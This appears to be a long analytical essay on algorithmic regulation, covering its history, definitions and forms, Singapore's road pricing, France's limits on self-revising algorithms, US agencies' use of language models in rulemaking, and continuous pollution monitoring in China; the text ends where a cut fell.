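# Algorithmic regulation: governing through data-driven monitoring, and whether it can be legitimate

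## What is algorithmic regulation, and what forms does it take?

Algorithmic regulation steers what people or firms do by continuously collecting data on them, using computers to compare the data with a goal or standard, and acting on the result. Simple examples are cameras that read number plates and trigger speeding fines, and software that card companies use to block suspicious payments. Governments and companies both regulate in this way. Nathalie Smuha's *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law* (2026) describes how public authorities increasingly use algorithmic systems to interpret, implement and enforce rules, on matters from welfare benefits to asylum claims.

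In this literature, "regulation" means any deliberate attempt to change behaviour or manage risk by setting a standard, gathering information and intervening. The regulator need not be a state, and the standard need not be a law. A delivery company that tracks its couriers and suspends the slow ones is regulating them. Regulation is algorithmic when the monitoring relies on data that are gathered continuously and processed by computer. Often the standard or the intervention relies on such data too. Regulation *of* algorithms, such as the European Union's rules on artificial intelligence, is a separate subject. The two overlap when a law applies to software that a regulator or a company uses to govern others.

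### A bridge in New York, 1965

The idea is much older than the name. On 24 August 1965, a dozen patrolmen surrounded Gloria Placente's car as she crossed the Willis Avenue bridge, while 125 reporters looked on. According to *The rise of data and the death of politics* (Morozov, 2014), the reporters had come for the launch of the New York police department's Operation Corral, short for Computer Oriented Retrieval of Auto Larcenists. Her plate number came over the police radio and an officer said "It's a hit!", according to *Traffic*, a TIME report from the week after.

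Officers in a patrol car at the bridge radioed the plate number of an oncoming car to a computer at police headquarters. According to Jones's 1966 newspaper article *Fighting Crime With Science*, the answer came back before the car reached the other side of the river, where the police could stop it.

Police forces had long kept lists of wanted vehicles and had officers who could pull a car over. But they could not compare the passing cars on a busy road with the whole list, so they caught wanted drivers largely by luck. The computer made that comparison possible. It also made it easy to look for more than one kind of offender at a time. The operation was named for car thieves, but in Jones's account the message that came back was that the police wanted the driver for a traffic violation.

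Corral still needed one officer to read out the plate and another to make the arrest. Cameras now read the plates, and in some places software sends out fines, making roadside stops unnecessary.

### Regulation as a control loop

The legal scholar Julia Black describes regulation as three functions: setting a standard, gathering information on whether people meet it, and intervening to bring their behaviour into line. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, name her account as the basis of the academic concept. Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken, writing in the London School of Economics collection *Algorithmic Regulation* (Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017), call the three parts directors, detectors and effectors. A thermostat has similar parts: a set temperature, a thermometer, and a switch that turns the boiler on and off. The parts form a loop because the intervention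 changes behaviour and the next measurement picks up the change. A speed limit that nobody checks is not regulation in this sense because it has no detector, and nor is a sensor that only feeds the traffic bulletin, because it has no effector.

The vocabulary comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, animals and organisations, which took shape in the 1940s. One of its founders, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, built a machine he called the homeostat. It had four linked electrical units, each with a magnet moved by currents from the others. When a magnet swung outside its permitted range, the machine changed its own connections at random until all four magnets settled. The homeostat therefore changed how it made corrections, whereas a thermostat only corrects the temperature. Ashby did not have to know beforehand which connections would work, but he did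 have to set the range that counted as stable.

Chile tried the idea on its economy. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government engaged Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and cybernetician, to help run its newly nationalised industries. Under Project Cybersyn, factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, where software flagged any that drifted out of their expected range and left people to intervene. A factory had some time to fix the problem before the alert went to the officials above it. The project ended when Allende fell in 1973. In the same period, the Uruguayan authorities used computers to classify all citizens by "degree of dangerousness", according to The Nation's *The Anti-Socialist Origins of Big Data*.

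Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, linked Beer to present-day Silicon Valley in a 2014 New Yorker essay, excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation*. He found that they shared a cybernetic principle but had very different politics. That seems right, and it is a reason for caution about any general verdict on the method, because a control loop needs a goal but does not determine whose goal it will be.

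### O'Reilly's proposal

Tim O'Reilly, an American technology publisher and investor, was an early user of the phrase "algorithmic regulation". In a remark quoted by the writer Tim McCormick, he applied it to Google, which tests the quality of its search results and removes the ones it judges bogus. In 2013 he developed the idea into a programme for government in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, his chapter of the collection *Beyond Transparency*.

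His complaint is that ordinary regulation fixes on rules and loses sight of outcomes. He tells a story about the former chief information officer of Honolulu, whose new colleagues objected that a change he wanted was against the law. He asked to see the law. It turned out to be a regulation, and then, when he asked to see that, a policy that somebody had set twenty years earlier. O'Reilly would have laws state goals, rights and limits, and leave them alone for a long time. The regulations beneath them he would treat as programmers treat code, which they revise constantly. The systems that already work like this have four things in common, he argues:

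1. a deep understanding of the outcome that people want;
2. measurement, in real time, of whether that outcome is coming about;
3. algorithms, meaning sets of rules, that make adjustments as new data arrive;
4. a periodic and deeper check on whether the algorithms themselves are correct and perform as expected.

His examples include the electronics that adjust a car's fuel mixture and the doctor who adjusts a dose, but his argument rests mainly on spam filters and credit cards. An email provider has a clear goal, to block junk and let real messages through. It learns quickly how well the filter is working, because users report missed junk and retrieve real messages from the junk folder. The filter's rules change in response to those reports, and engineers can periodically test the whole system on mail they have sorted by hand. Card companies handle fraud in a similar way, comparing charges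 with the cardholder's habits as they arrive and blocking those that look wrong.

O'Reilly contrasts this with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. After Bernard Madoff's fraud, the commission adopted models that flag hedge funds whose results clearly beat those of other funds with the same stated method. Using a statistical signal to choose whom to investigate is called risk targeting. But a flag only starts a long investigation and negotiation, one case at a time. O'Reilly wants government to be able to deal with every offender at once, as Google does by changing its rules when it finds a new kind of spam.

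O'Reilly's analogies support his case less than he suggests. A misfiled email is easy to recover, and a customer with a bad spam filter can change provider. O'Reilly himself relies on this ability to leave when he defends Google, which would lose users to Bing if its results got worse. But taxpayers cannot switch to another tax office. Almost everyone also agrees on what a spam filter is for, while people often disagree about the aims of public policy. McCormick told O'Reilly in February 2014 that many public questions are "wicked problems", a term from a 1973 essay, and that because people bring competing values to them, there may be no single desired outcome to understand deeply. Central banks, O'Reilly's best example from government, have a goal that he thinks most people accept. Agreement is harder to reach on traffic rules. He says that their aim is safety and that slow cars are only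 a means to it, but people who live beside a road may also want quiet, and drivers want to get home. Real-time measurement cannot determine how much of one goal to give up for another.

O'Reilly concedes that such systems carry dangers, since they add to the power of regulators and data collected for one purpose attract other uses. He mentions agencies that asked for intelligence data, gathered to fight terrorism abroad, to help them pursue copyright infringement at home. He proposes strictly limiting how the data are used and keeping them open to audit. For instance, a system that tracks speed need not store a car's location while the driver stays within the limit.

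### Yeung's definition

The academic concept comes from a 2017 article by Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham. In Ulbricht and Yeung's restatement, algorithmic regulation consists of sustained, intentional attempts to influence behaviour or manage risk through algorithmic decision-making. The system continually computes knowledge from data about the activity it regulates, and acts on that knowledge to pursue a goal specified beforehand.

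O'Reilly defines algorithmic regulation by listing what a good system has, while Yeung's definition covers a kind of system, good or bad. A fraud detector with an unclear aim, stale data and no audit fails most of O'Reilly's conditions, so a supporter of his proposal can say that it was never algorithmic regulation. By Yeung's definition it is algorithmic regulation that went wrong, and the harm to its victims belongs in the evidence. Her definition is better for finding out how the method performs, because a definition that admits only well-made systems excludes badly made ones from the evidence. O'Reilly also requires rules that adjust themselves, whereas Yeung's definition includes a computer that enforces the same fixed rule for thirty years. O'Reilly writes as an advocate, while Yeung mainly examines whether such systems are legitimate.

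The word "intentional" excludes software that shapes behaviour without anyone having set out to regulate, such as a navigation app that fills a quiet street with cars. Katzenbach and Ulbricht's *Algorithmic governance* (2019) uses the broader term "governance" for the ways digital technologies produce social order in public administration, the management of workers and online communication. Ulbricht and Yeung treat regulation as the deliberate part of governance. They also think "regulation" is more accurate, because the rules are mostly imposed on the people subject to these systems and seldom negotiated with them. Smuha uses the term more narrowly. In *Aligning Algorithmic Regulation and the Rule of Law*, the opening of her 2024 book, she reserves it for public authorities that use algorithms to inform or take administrative acts. Her usage suits a study of the rule of law, but it leaves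 out companies such as Uber, whose control over drivers is among the most thorough examples of algorithmic regulation.

Is any of this new, given that inspectors have measured things and punished people for centuries? Lodge and Mennicken offer five candidates for what sets the algorithmic kind apart:

- Algorithms can learn, on the basis of code that outsiders cannot easily inspect.
- They have vast computing power.
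- They can store enough data to make comparisons nobody could make before.
- They detect quietly, since users click their consent to terms they have not read.
- They often change behaviour by arranging people's options and defaults, where older regulators would have issued a command.

They see processing and storage as differences of degree but learning as a difference in kind, because the algorithm itself does much of the updating. They qualify this by noting that somebody chose the initial settings and the data, and that no algorithm is neutral. A plain speed camera has hardly any of the five features, so the features are better read as tendencies than as requirements for counting as algorithmic regulation.

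### The eight forms

Yeung classifies the systems by which of two options they use at each of three points in the control loop. The standard is either fixed or adaptive (changed by the system as new data arrive). The information is either a record of what has happened, to which the system reacts, or a prediction, on which it acts in advance. The intervention is either automatic, where the system applies a sanction or a block with no human decision in the individual case, or a recommendation, which leaves the decision to a person. The combinations give eight forms.

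Speeding shows the differences well because governments have tried many ways to control it. *Algorithmic governance* (Gritsenko and Wood, 2020) traces the British rules from a limit of four miles an hour in 1865, through twenty in 1903, to the plate-reading cameras of recent decades. Police could not watch every road, so engineers looked for substitutes such as the speed bump, which the physicist Arthur Holly Compton designed in 1953 to slow traffic near his university in St. Louis. A bump changes behaviour without collecting data, so it is regulation by design but not algorithmic regulation. Plate-reading cameras do collect data, and European countries adopted them at very different rates. In a 2008 comparison cited in the paper, Greece, Poland, Lithuania and the Czech Republic still registered speeding vehicles by hand, while Britain had the most automated system.

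One highway authority could try all eight forms on a single road with a speed limit of 80 kilometres an hour.

| Standard | Acts on | Intervention | What happens on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Past data | Automatic | A camera records a car at 95. Software sends the owner a fine. |
| Fixed | Past data | Recommendation | A camera records a car at 95. Software proposes a fine, and an officer decides whether to issue it. |
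| Fixed | Prediction | Automatic | Software calculates that an accelerating car is about to pass 80 and cuts its engine power first. |
| Fixed | Prediction | Recommendation | Software forecasts the hours at which drivers are likeliest to exceed 80 and advises the police when to send a patrol. |
| Adaptive | Past data | Automatic | Software keeps resetting the limit from traffic, weather and accident data. It fines any driver whom the camera records above the limit of that minute. |
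| Adaptive | Past data | Recommendation | The limit moves in the same way. Software lists the drivers who exceeded it, and an officer decides whom to fine. |
| Adaptive | Prediction | Automatic | The limit moves, and software slows each car that it expects to break the limit now in force. |
| Adaptive | Prediction | Recommendation | The limit moves, and software warns a driver on the dashboard that she will soon be over it. She decides whether to brake. |

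Operation Corral belongs with the systems that have a fixed standard, react to past data and recommend, because the system did not change the list of wanted plates, the offence had already happened, and officers made the arrest. O'Reilly's spam filter differs on all three counts: its standard adapts, it makes a prediction about each message, and it blocks automatically. His chapter covers more than one category in the table. He begins with automatic tickets for anyone above the posted limit, grants that most people would find them alarming, and then imagines a limit that adjusts to traffic and weather. Only the later version meets his condition that the rules adjust to new data.

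The line between fixed and adaptive standards is not always clear. Suppose an engineer sets a speed limit in advance of 80 in dry weather and 60 in rain. The number on the sign changes, but the rule does not, so the standard is arguably still fixed. If the software instead analyses accident data, finds that 60 is too fast in rain and lowers the limit to 50 without anyone's approval, the standard is plainly adaptive, though a driver could not tell the two signs apart. Gritsenko and Wood run into the same difficulty with driverless cars, which adjust their speed to the weather, the visibility and the distance from other vehicles. They nonetheless describe a future full of such cars as one of fixed rules laid down beforehand, with people involved only when they design the algorithm or when it malfunctions. It therefore helps to ask who has the authority to change an "adaptive" system's formula,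 and whether anybody has to approve the change.

Although every prediction rests on past data, acting on a prediction is clearly different from acting on a record, because the person affected has not yet done anything. That is probably why automatic action on a prediction usually blocks or slows people. Most people would find it absurd to fine drivers for an offence they were about to commit, but they see a car that prevents them from speeding as having a safety feature.

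Automatic enforcement can still allow for human review. Gritsenko and Wood describe how authorities in Britain and Cyprus send a vehicle's registered owner a fine, much like an invoice, which the owner can contest in court. The Cypriot police present their evidence only if somebody disputes the fine, so people examine disputed cases closely and the rest hardly at all. The classification doesn't cover whether such systems also make roads safer, which has to be measured.

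### Refinements of the scheme

*Extending the framework of algorithmic regulation* (Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht, 2022) builds on Yeung's scheme and renames its three components. Information gathering becomes *representation*, standard-setting becomes *direction*, and behaviour modification becomes *intervention*. The first change is the most important, because "gathering" suggests that the facts already exist to be collected, whereas people construct a representation from categories and numbers that they could have chosen differently. The cameras in the road example above represent danger as speed, so they don't detect a tired driver, or one who keeps to 78 while reading a message. The paper also divides each component further so that researchers can compare real systems in detail, and applies the framework to Uber's management of its drivers.

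Rocco Bellanova and Marieke de Goede approached the scheme from security studies, examining one programme that uses air passengers' booking records and another that searches international bank-transfer data for terrorist financing. Ulbricht and Yeung report two findings that strain the original concept. One concerns the risk flag, which singles a person out for further scrutiny by human officers. The flag falls somewhere between the recommendations at one end of Yeung's scheme and the automatic sanctions at the other. Formally, the software only recommends a check, but a flagged traveller may already have missed a connection and been questioned in a side room, with no accusation to rebut and no penalty to appeal. Similarly, a driver whose number plate is flagged for a roadside check can lose half an hour even though the officer is free to let them go and usually will.

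O'Reilly and Yeung both assume that somebody has specified what the system is for. Bellanova and de Goede observe that in security work the aim can be vague and can shift as the programme goes on, since "security" is not a measurable quantity. It seems wiser to treat a vague goal as a defect of the regulator than to say that a system without a stated goal is not algorithmic regulation, which would keep the definition tidy but exclude some of the most consequential systems in use.

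Fleur Johns and Caroline Compton test the limits of algorithmic regulation with two United Nations platforms, Haze Gazer and CycloMon, which map air pollution from fires and the effects of cyclones. Ulbricht and Yeung classify both as algorithmic surveillance instead, because neither platform recommends or enforces anything. But just one added rule, such as requiring officials to inspect a plantation when the map shows a certain colour, would make the map the monitoring part of a regulatory system.

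### What the evidence has to answer

Four questions run through the arguments over these systems.

To judge whether algorithmic regulation works, a regulator needs to know whether it has advanced the goal itself. Most systems track a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal, and people can game it by changing the measurement, or their behaviour around it, without advancing the goal. For example, drivers brake at a speed camera and speed up after it. Official enthusiasm for a system is also poor evidence that it works. Ulbricht and Yeung point to the contact-tracing apps of the Covid-19 pandemic, which governments adopted eagerly but which did far less to limit the spread of infection than their backers had expected.

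*Who gains power?* Lodge and Mennicken expect data analysts to gain power at the expense of other professions. Smuha worries about the executive branch of government gaining power. Whoever translates a legal text into code settles questions of interpretation that may look merely technical. Afterwards the authority can change a parameter overnight for everybody subject to the system, without having to persuade any official who might have objected. Companies that run platforms, meaning software that matches and manages people who deal with one another, have similar power over their users.

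Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Placente could at least find the officer who had stopped her. A modern risk score may involve an agency, a software supplier and several sources of data, and the people who built the model may be unable to trace how it reached a given result.

A card company's customers can cancel their contract, but a state that fines a driver or stops a benefit is coercing people who cannot leave. It therefore needs legitimacy, the property that gives a coercive process the right to rule. If people put up with a system, or even like it, that shows only that they perceive it as legitimate. Good results might make a system legitimate if outcomes are what justify coercion. But if people are also owed reasons they can understand and dispute, a system could meet all its targets and still lack legitimacy.

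## Can software set and revise the rules?

O'Reilly's call for rules that adjust to new data raises the question of how much of a rule software should be able to change. It might change only a number, such as a toll price, in a formula that officials have published. It might change the formula itself, or draft and delete the text of rules. Governments have decades of experience with software that adjusts numbers. They worry more about formulas that rewrite themselves, and France has restricted their use. Since 2025, some US agencies have also tried using language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write rules.

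### Singapore's road tolls

Singapore has run Electronic Road Pricing (ERP) since 1998. Overhead gantries collect a fee by radio from each vehicle that passes beneath them during charging hours. The fee is meant to keep traffic moving at 45 to 65 km/h on expressways and 20 to 30 km/h on arterial roads, according to the Ministry of Transport's *How ERP works as a speed booster*. The fee at a gantry goes up if traffic there is slower than that and down if it is faster.

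It makes sense to cut the toll on an expressway that flows at 75 km/h in the rush hour. The road has room for more cars, so the toll is deterring drivers who would hardly have slowed anyone down. The upper limit stops the charge from going higher than congestion requires.

The Land Transport Authority (LTA), the agency that runs the scheme, sets a rate for each half-hour at each charging point. LTA's *Revised ERP Rates from 23 March 2026* (2026) raised the charge between 7:30 and 8:00 in the morning from 3 to 4 Singapore dollars on one stretch of the Kallang–Paya Lebar Expressway, after the Defu Flyover. Suppose that traffic in that half-hour had averaged 41 km/h. That is below the floor of 45, so LTA would have added a dollar. If the next review found an average of 52, the charge would stay at $4, and at 70 it would come down. The rates apply per "passenger car unit", so the charge for a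 lorry that counted as two cars would have gone from $6 to $8.

The new price does not follow automatically from the measurements. LTA reviews the rates quarterly, according to the motoring magazine Torque, and announces the result. In LTA's *Revised ERP Rates from 24 November 2025* (2025), speeds measured in October led to an announcement in mid-November and one-dollar rises at four locations on 2 January. Drivers had more than six weeks' warning, but the January rates were based on October traffic. Some reviews leave the rates unchanged, as in LTA's *No changes to ERP rates* (2024).

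LTA also departs from the formula when it sees a reason to. In spring 2022 speeds fell below the range in 19 time periods, but LTA's *Revision of ERP rates* (2022) put off six of the increases until after the school holidays. LTA cuts rates in advance when it expects quiet roads, as it did for 18 time periods in June 2026 under its *Revised ERP Rates from 2 June 2026* (2026). The clearest departure is in Orchard, the main shopping district, which has had no charge since the lockdown of April 2020. MustShareNews' *ERP will resume in Orchard area if road congestion worsens* reports that speeds there had been persistently below the range since October 2025. Under the published formula alone, drivers in Orchard would already have been paying, but by the June holidays LTA was still only considering a charge, which would start if congestion worsened in the next quarter. Bringing back a charge after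 six free years is probably harder to defend than adding a dollar to an existing one.

The ministry says that drivers on priced roads have smoother and shorter journeys. That is plausible, but the reviews can't prove it, because many other things affect traffic. For example, LTA attributed the slow roads of 2022 to the easing of workplace restrictions. If speeds recover after a toll rise, the toll may be the cause, or people may have changed their hours for another reason. A proper test would compare priced roads with similar unpriced ones, or the minutes just before and after a charge begins. The prices have not ended congestion permanently, either. LTA's *Revised ERP Rates from 1 September 2025* (2025) reported persistently slow traffic on two expressways, one of them the Kallang–Paya Lebar, when the agency was charging at fewer places and hours than before the pandemic.

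Singapore is now replacing the gantries with a satellite-based system, ERP 2.0. According to the consumer site DollarsAndSense, the gantries are being removed gradually from the end of 2025, with visual markers to show drivers where the charging points are. Rates still apply to half-hour periods. But moving a charging point will largely mean changing data instead of doing construction work, which would make it much easier for LTA to charge on more roads or change prices more often.

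### A price that moves every few minutes

Tolls already change much more often on some American highways, which have toll lanes beside free ones. Sensors measure how full the toll lane is, and every few minutes software resets the price to keep the lane flowing. Drivers see the price on a sign just before the entrance. With an update every five minutes, a three-hour morning peak has 36 prices, whereas Singapore has six over the same period and usually leaves them unchanged for months.

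Officials cannot approve 36 prices in a morning, so they approve the formula, including its target speed, the size of each price step and perhaps a maximum price. In Singapore, a person can question a bad price before it takes effect, whereas on the toll lane it takes effect at once and a person notices later, if at all. But the toll lane can respond to a crash at 7:40, which Singapore's tolls cannot do. Singapore's drivers can look up next month's price and change their working hours or take a bus. A driver approaching a toll lane has only seconds to decide, but can use the free lane next to it.

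A fast formula also depends more on its assumptions. Such formulas usually assume that a higher price deters drivers, but some drivers may take a high price as a sign that the free lanes are jammed, and pay because of it. If enough of them did, the software would respond to the extra cars by raising the price again. An engineer who saw this in the data would rewrite the formula, and it would be a small further step for software to detect the pattern and rewrite the formula itself.

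### Why France restricted formulas that rewrite themselves

France's constitutional court has ruled on that step. In 2018 the French parliament passed a data-protection law that let public authorities make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged it, arguing in part that a self-learning program makes its own rules, so an authority that relied on one would be giving away its power to make rules.

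In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the law, but held that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. It reasoned roughly that the authority gave away no rule-making power, because the law only allowed it to apply criteria it had defined in advance. The authority also had to tell people that it had used an algorithm, and let them appeal to an official who could not rely on the algorithm alone. It had to keep control of the program and any changes to it, because otherwise it could not explain to a person, in detail and in terms she could understand, how the program had handled her case.

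This is narrower than a ban on machine learning. A self-revising program may advise an official who makes the decision. A program may also learn a new formula from last year's cases if the authority checks and approves it before use. Singapore's tolls would pass easily, and so would a toll lane with a fixed formula. A fraud detector that retrained itself every night and stopped people's benefits the next morning would fail.

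It is hard to say what should count as "validation". An official might sign off each new version of a model with thousands of learned weights after seeing that its accuracy has risen by half a point, yet be unable to tell a claimant why his score changed between March and April. Since the court derived its condition from the duty to explain, her approval shouldn't be enough. Many statistical models that never revise themselves would also struggle to meet this demanding standard. The court's underlying concern, then, was with rules that nobody in the authority can explain, and self-revision is one easy way to produce them.

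### Language models and the text of rules

The US government has gone furthest in letting software work on the wording of rules. The idea started modestly in 2023, when the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, published a study of tools that search the rule book for outdated or redundant rules, typing errors and wrong cross-references. Supporters of deregulation still make a similar case. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* recommends using AI to find duplication and departures from what Congress authorised, so that staff know where to look. It also warns that a court could strike down a final rule over even a small error.

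The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team first led by Elon Musk, had much larger ambitions. E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI* describes a DOGE presentation of 1 July 2025, first reported by the Washington Post, which claimed that half of all federal regulations could be eliminated. The White House said only that it was exploring "all options". DOGE's AI tool, SweetREX, was named after its creator, an economics undergraduate, and ran mainly on Google's Gemini model. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem report in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* that DOGE used it on more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations. The tool also reportedly wrote all of the deregulatory measures at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

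How the housing department used the results matters more than the model. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, published instructions to the department's staff that made elimination "the default case". Anyone who disagreed had to give reasons in a spreadsheet, while those who agreed presumably did not. For a lawyer with two hundred proposed cuts and a deadline, the easy course is to let most of them through. The prompt also favored cuts, because it instructed the model to look for overreach and unnecessary burdens, and a model given that instruction will return a long list whatever the state of the rules.

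The Department of Transportation planned to use AI to draft regulations. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than a hundred of its staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation, ProPublica reported the following month. He typed in a topic from the audience and got something that looked like a proposed rule, but one attendee recalled that it lacked the legally binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues, "We don't need the perfect rule on XYZ," and "We want good enough." He wanted rules to go from idea to finished draft in 30 days, and said that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes for its part.

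Staff who write the department's rules called this irresponsible, since the rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. Mike Horton, the department's acting head of AI until the previous August, compared the plan to giving the work to a high school intern. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought agencies should try the tools but be very sceptical of them, because producing a lot of text is not the same as making a good decision.

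By late 2026 the known results fell well short of the claims. The administration had wanted half of all rules gone by 20 January 2026. Its regulatory plan that summer targeted 702 rules, a tiny part of the federal rule book (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*). It is unclear how many of them a model had picked out. FedScoop's source could not tell from the housing department's documents whether the department had repealed or written any rule based on SweetREX's recommendations. The transport department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished when ProPublica reported on it. Other departments are building similar tools. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, mentions one at the Treasury that finds rules to rescind and drafts the documents.

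The best-established use was sorting public comments on proposed rules. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that marks each comment as for, against or neutral. The transport department had a similar one. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, said at a panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors once did this job by photocopying comments and cutting them up. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights lawyer on the same panel, warned that an official could easily tell the software to drop every comment that mentions race.

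The main legal obstacle is the Administrative Procedure Act. Agencies generally have to repeal a rule the same way they made it, by publishing a proposal, taking comments and giving reasons, and courts can overturn a decision that lacks a reasoned basis. Goodwin and Salem argue that a language model makes that basis impossible to check. Courts don't allow an agency to rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. A model may have absorbed such factors, including racial stereotypes, from the internet text it was trained on, and the agency would never know. The usual contracts for commercial software don't entitle the agency to find out either. Goodwin and Salem want agencies to buy such models through slower, negotiated contracts with terms on training data and audits.

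That seems too strong as a general objection. Nobody can see inside a human drafter's head either, so courts judge the reasons the agency publishes. If an official checks a model's draft against the evidence and the law, and adopts reasons she can defend, it should not matter much who wrote the first version. The objection is much stronger against a procedure like the housing department's, where staff had to give reasons for keeping a rule but not for accepting a cut, so the published reasons for a repeal might be ones no official had thought through. Unlike complaints about mistakes, this objection will not weaken as models improve.

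The argument depends on whether agencies have enough staff to check AI drafts. The transport department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department said staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If the same is true of rulemaking, human review, the best defence of AI drafting, will often be missing.

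### Rules that wait for the software

Software could also affect when a rule begins. Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, two legal scholars who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI, propose a way to do this in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026). They expect AI to reduce the cost of following rules by taking over much of the work, such as testing models, filing reports and watching for security incidents. A legislature that is afraid of regulating too early could therefore pass a law now that takes effect only when software can check compliance cheaply. O'Keefe and Frazier call this an automatability trigger.

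Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who, without permission, exports the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of certain dangerous AI systems. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that would make an untrained person at least 50% likelier to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost. The law would start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that a tool existed which could:

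- tell whether a model is covered, with at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives;
- cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation, on fair terms for every firm;
- give a readable summary for a person to review.

The price looks reasonable, at a thousandth of the minimum training cost. The false positives are manageable too. If firms tested 1,000 models and five were dangerous, the tool would wrongly flag about ten harmless ones, and people could review all fifteen. The main problem is false negatives, because somebody has to show that the tool misses no more than one dangerous model in a hundred. Even if it caught every dangerous model in a trial, the trial would have to be large. A tool with a true miss rate of 1% would catch all n dangerous models with probability 0.99^n, which stays above 5% until n reaches 299. It is hard to see where about 300 known dangerous models would come from,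 and creating them would be reckless. Establishing whether each one is dangerous also currently takes slow, expensive tests by human experts. The Secretary could accept weaker evidence, but then the statute's 1% limit would have very little effect.

The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. Automation can't make some duties cheaper, such as a compulsory six-month wait before releasing a model. The savings that firms would make are hard to define and measure. A criminal could use the checking tool in reverse, as a training signal for a model that helps build pathogens. Dangerous abilities might also arrive before the software that detects them, in which case the law would come too late.

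That last weakness is the most serious. Singapore's toll goes up when traffic gets worse, so the rule responds to the harm it is meant to prevent. The trigger responds to the cost of compliance, and a model can become dangerous while checking it is still expensive. The Secretary's discretion adds to the risk of delay, since an administration that disliked the law could keep finding every tool inadequate. O'Keefe and Frazier hope that the prospect of a market will encourage companies to build the tools. It may encourage the companies that would sell them, but AI developers, who know the most about their own models, would be better off if no tool ever met the test. Much also remains to be built. In January, Marino and Lane (2026) were still proposing automated compliance with AI rules as a new field of research in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*.

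A legislature could fix the worst of this by having the law take effect on a set date or when the tool arrives, whichever comes first. Firms would then lose the guarantee of cheap compliance, which was the attraction for people who fear early regulation. Waiting for the tool seems a sensible bargain for a rule about paperwork, because little is lost by the delay, but it is a poor one for a rule about pathogens.

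## Does continuous monitoring make polluters cleaner?

Any rule that adjusts to data depends on the data being right, and researchers have checked the accuracy of pollution data more thoroughly than that of almost any other kind. China and India, where inspectors used to take occasional samples, have installed instruments that send readings to the regulator around the clock. Satellites provide a rough second measurement that local officials cannot tamper with. Continuous monitoring may fail to reduce air pollution either because the readings are false or because nobody acts on accurate ones.

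### The day the readings became automatic

Chinese cities used to measure their own air, many with manual equipment. The central government considered pollution when promoting city leaders, so leaders who wanted promotion had a motive to report clean air. From 2013 the government replaced the manual stations with automatic ones that sent it readings in real time.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the changeover to estimate how much pollution the cities had been hiding. Their method, regression discontinuity, compares measurements from just before and just after a cut-off date. Connecting a new instrument doesn't make a city's air dirtier, so if the reported figure jumps on that day and the weather can't account for it, the old figure was probably too low. The researchers made 654 of these comparisons. Because cities automated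 on different days, a single dust storm or holiday is unlikely to explain the overall result.

Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. On average, a city with a true level of 135 micrograms per cubic metre would have been reporting about 100, hiding roughly a quarter of its pollution.

The new instruments might have read higher than the old ones, but that would not obviously explain why poorer and more polluted cities had underreported more, as Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) found in the working paper of the same title. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and got similar ones with several other ways of handling the weather data. They also checked satellite measurements of haze to see whether the air itself had changed on those days. The full sample showed no jump. With different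 weather data, one part of the sample did, but the jump was too small to matter. The 35% figure therefore looks sound.

Online searches for face masks rose by 200% after automation, and searches for air filters rose by 28%. People had apparently been buying less protection than they would have if they had known how polluted the air was. Accurate readings were therefore useful to residents even if no factory changed its behaviour.

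Automation did not end the misreporting. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, compared local governments' figures in five cities with readings from monitors at US diplomatic posts. They concluded that some local governments still misreported between 2015 and 2017, particularly when pollution was high.

### More enforcement near the monitors

In January 2015 the programme reached the last 177 Chinese cities, none of which had systematic air monitoring before. *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2020) uses 55,000 environmental enforcement records from these cities to compare firms within 10 km of a new monitor with firms farther away in the same city. The chance that officials would act against a nearby firm over air pollution rose by 60%, but from a very low level. Officials acted against about 1.3% of firms in an average year, so most polluters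 still faced little risk of enforcement.

Officials also targeted enforcement better. They punished heavy polluters more severely and stepped up enforcement in dry spells, when there was less rain to clear the air. Enforcement over water and solid waste did not change, which suggests that the monitors caused the improvement, rather than a general environmental campaign.

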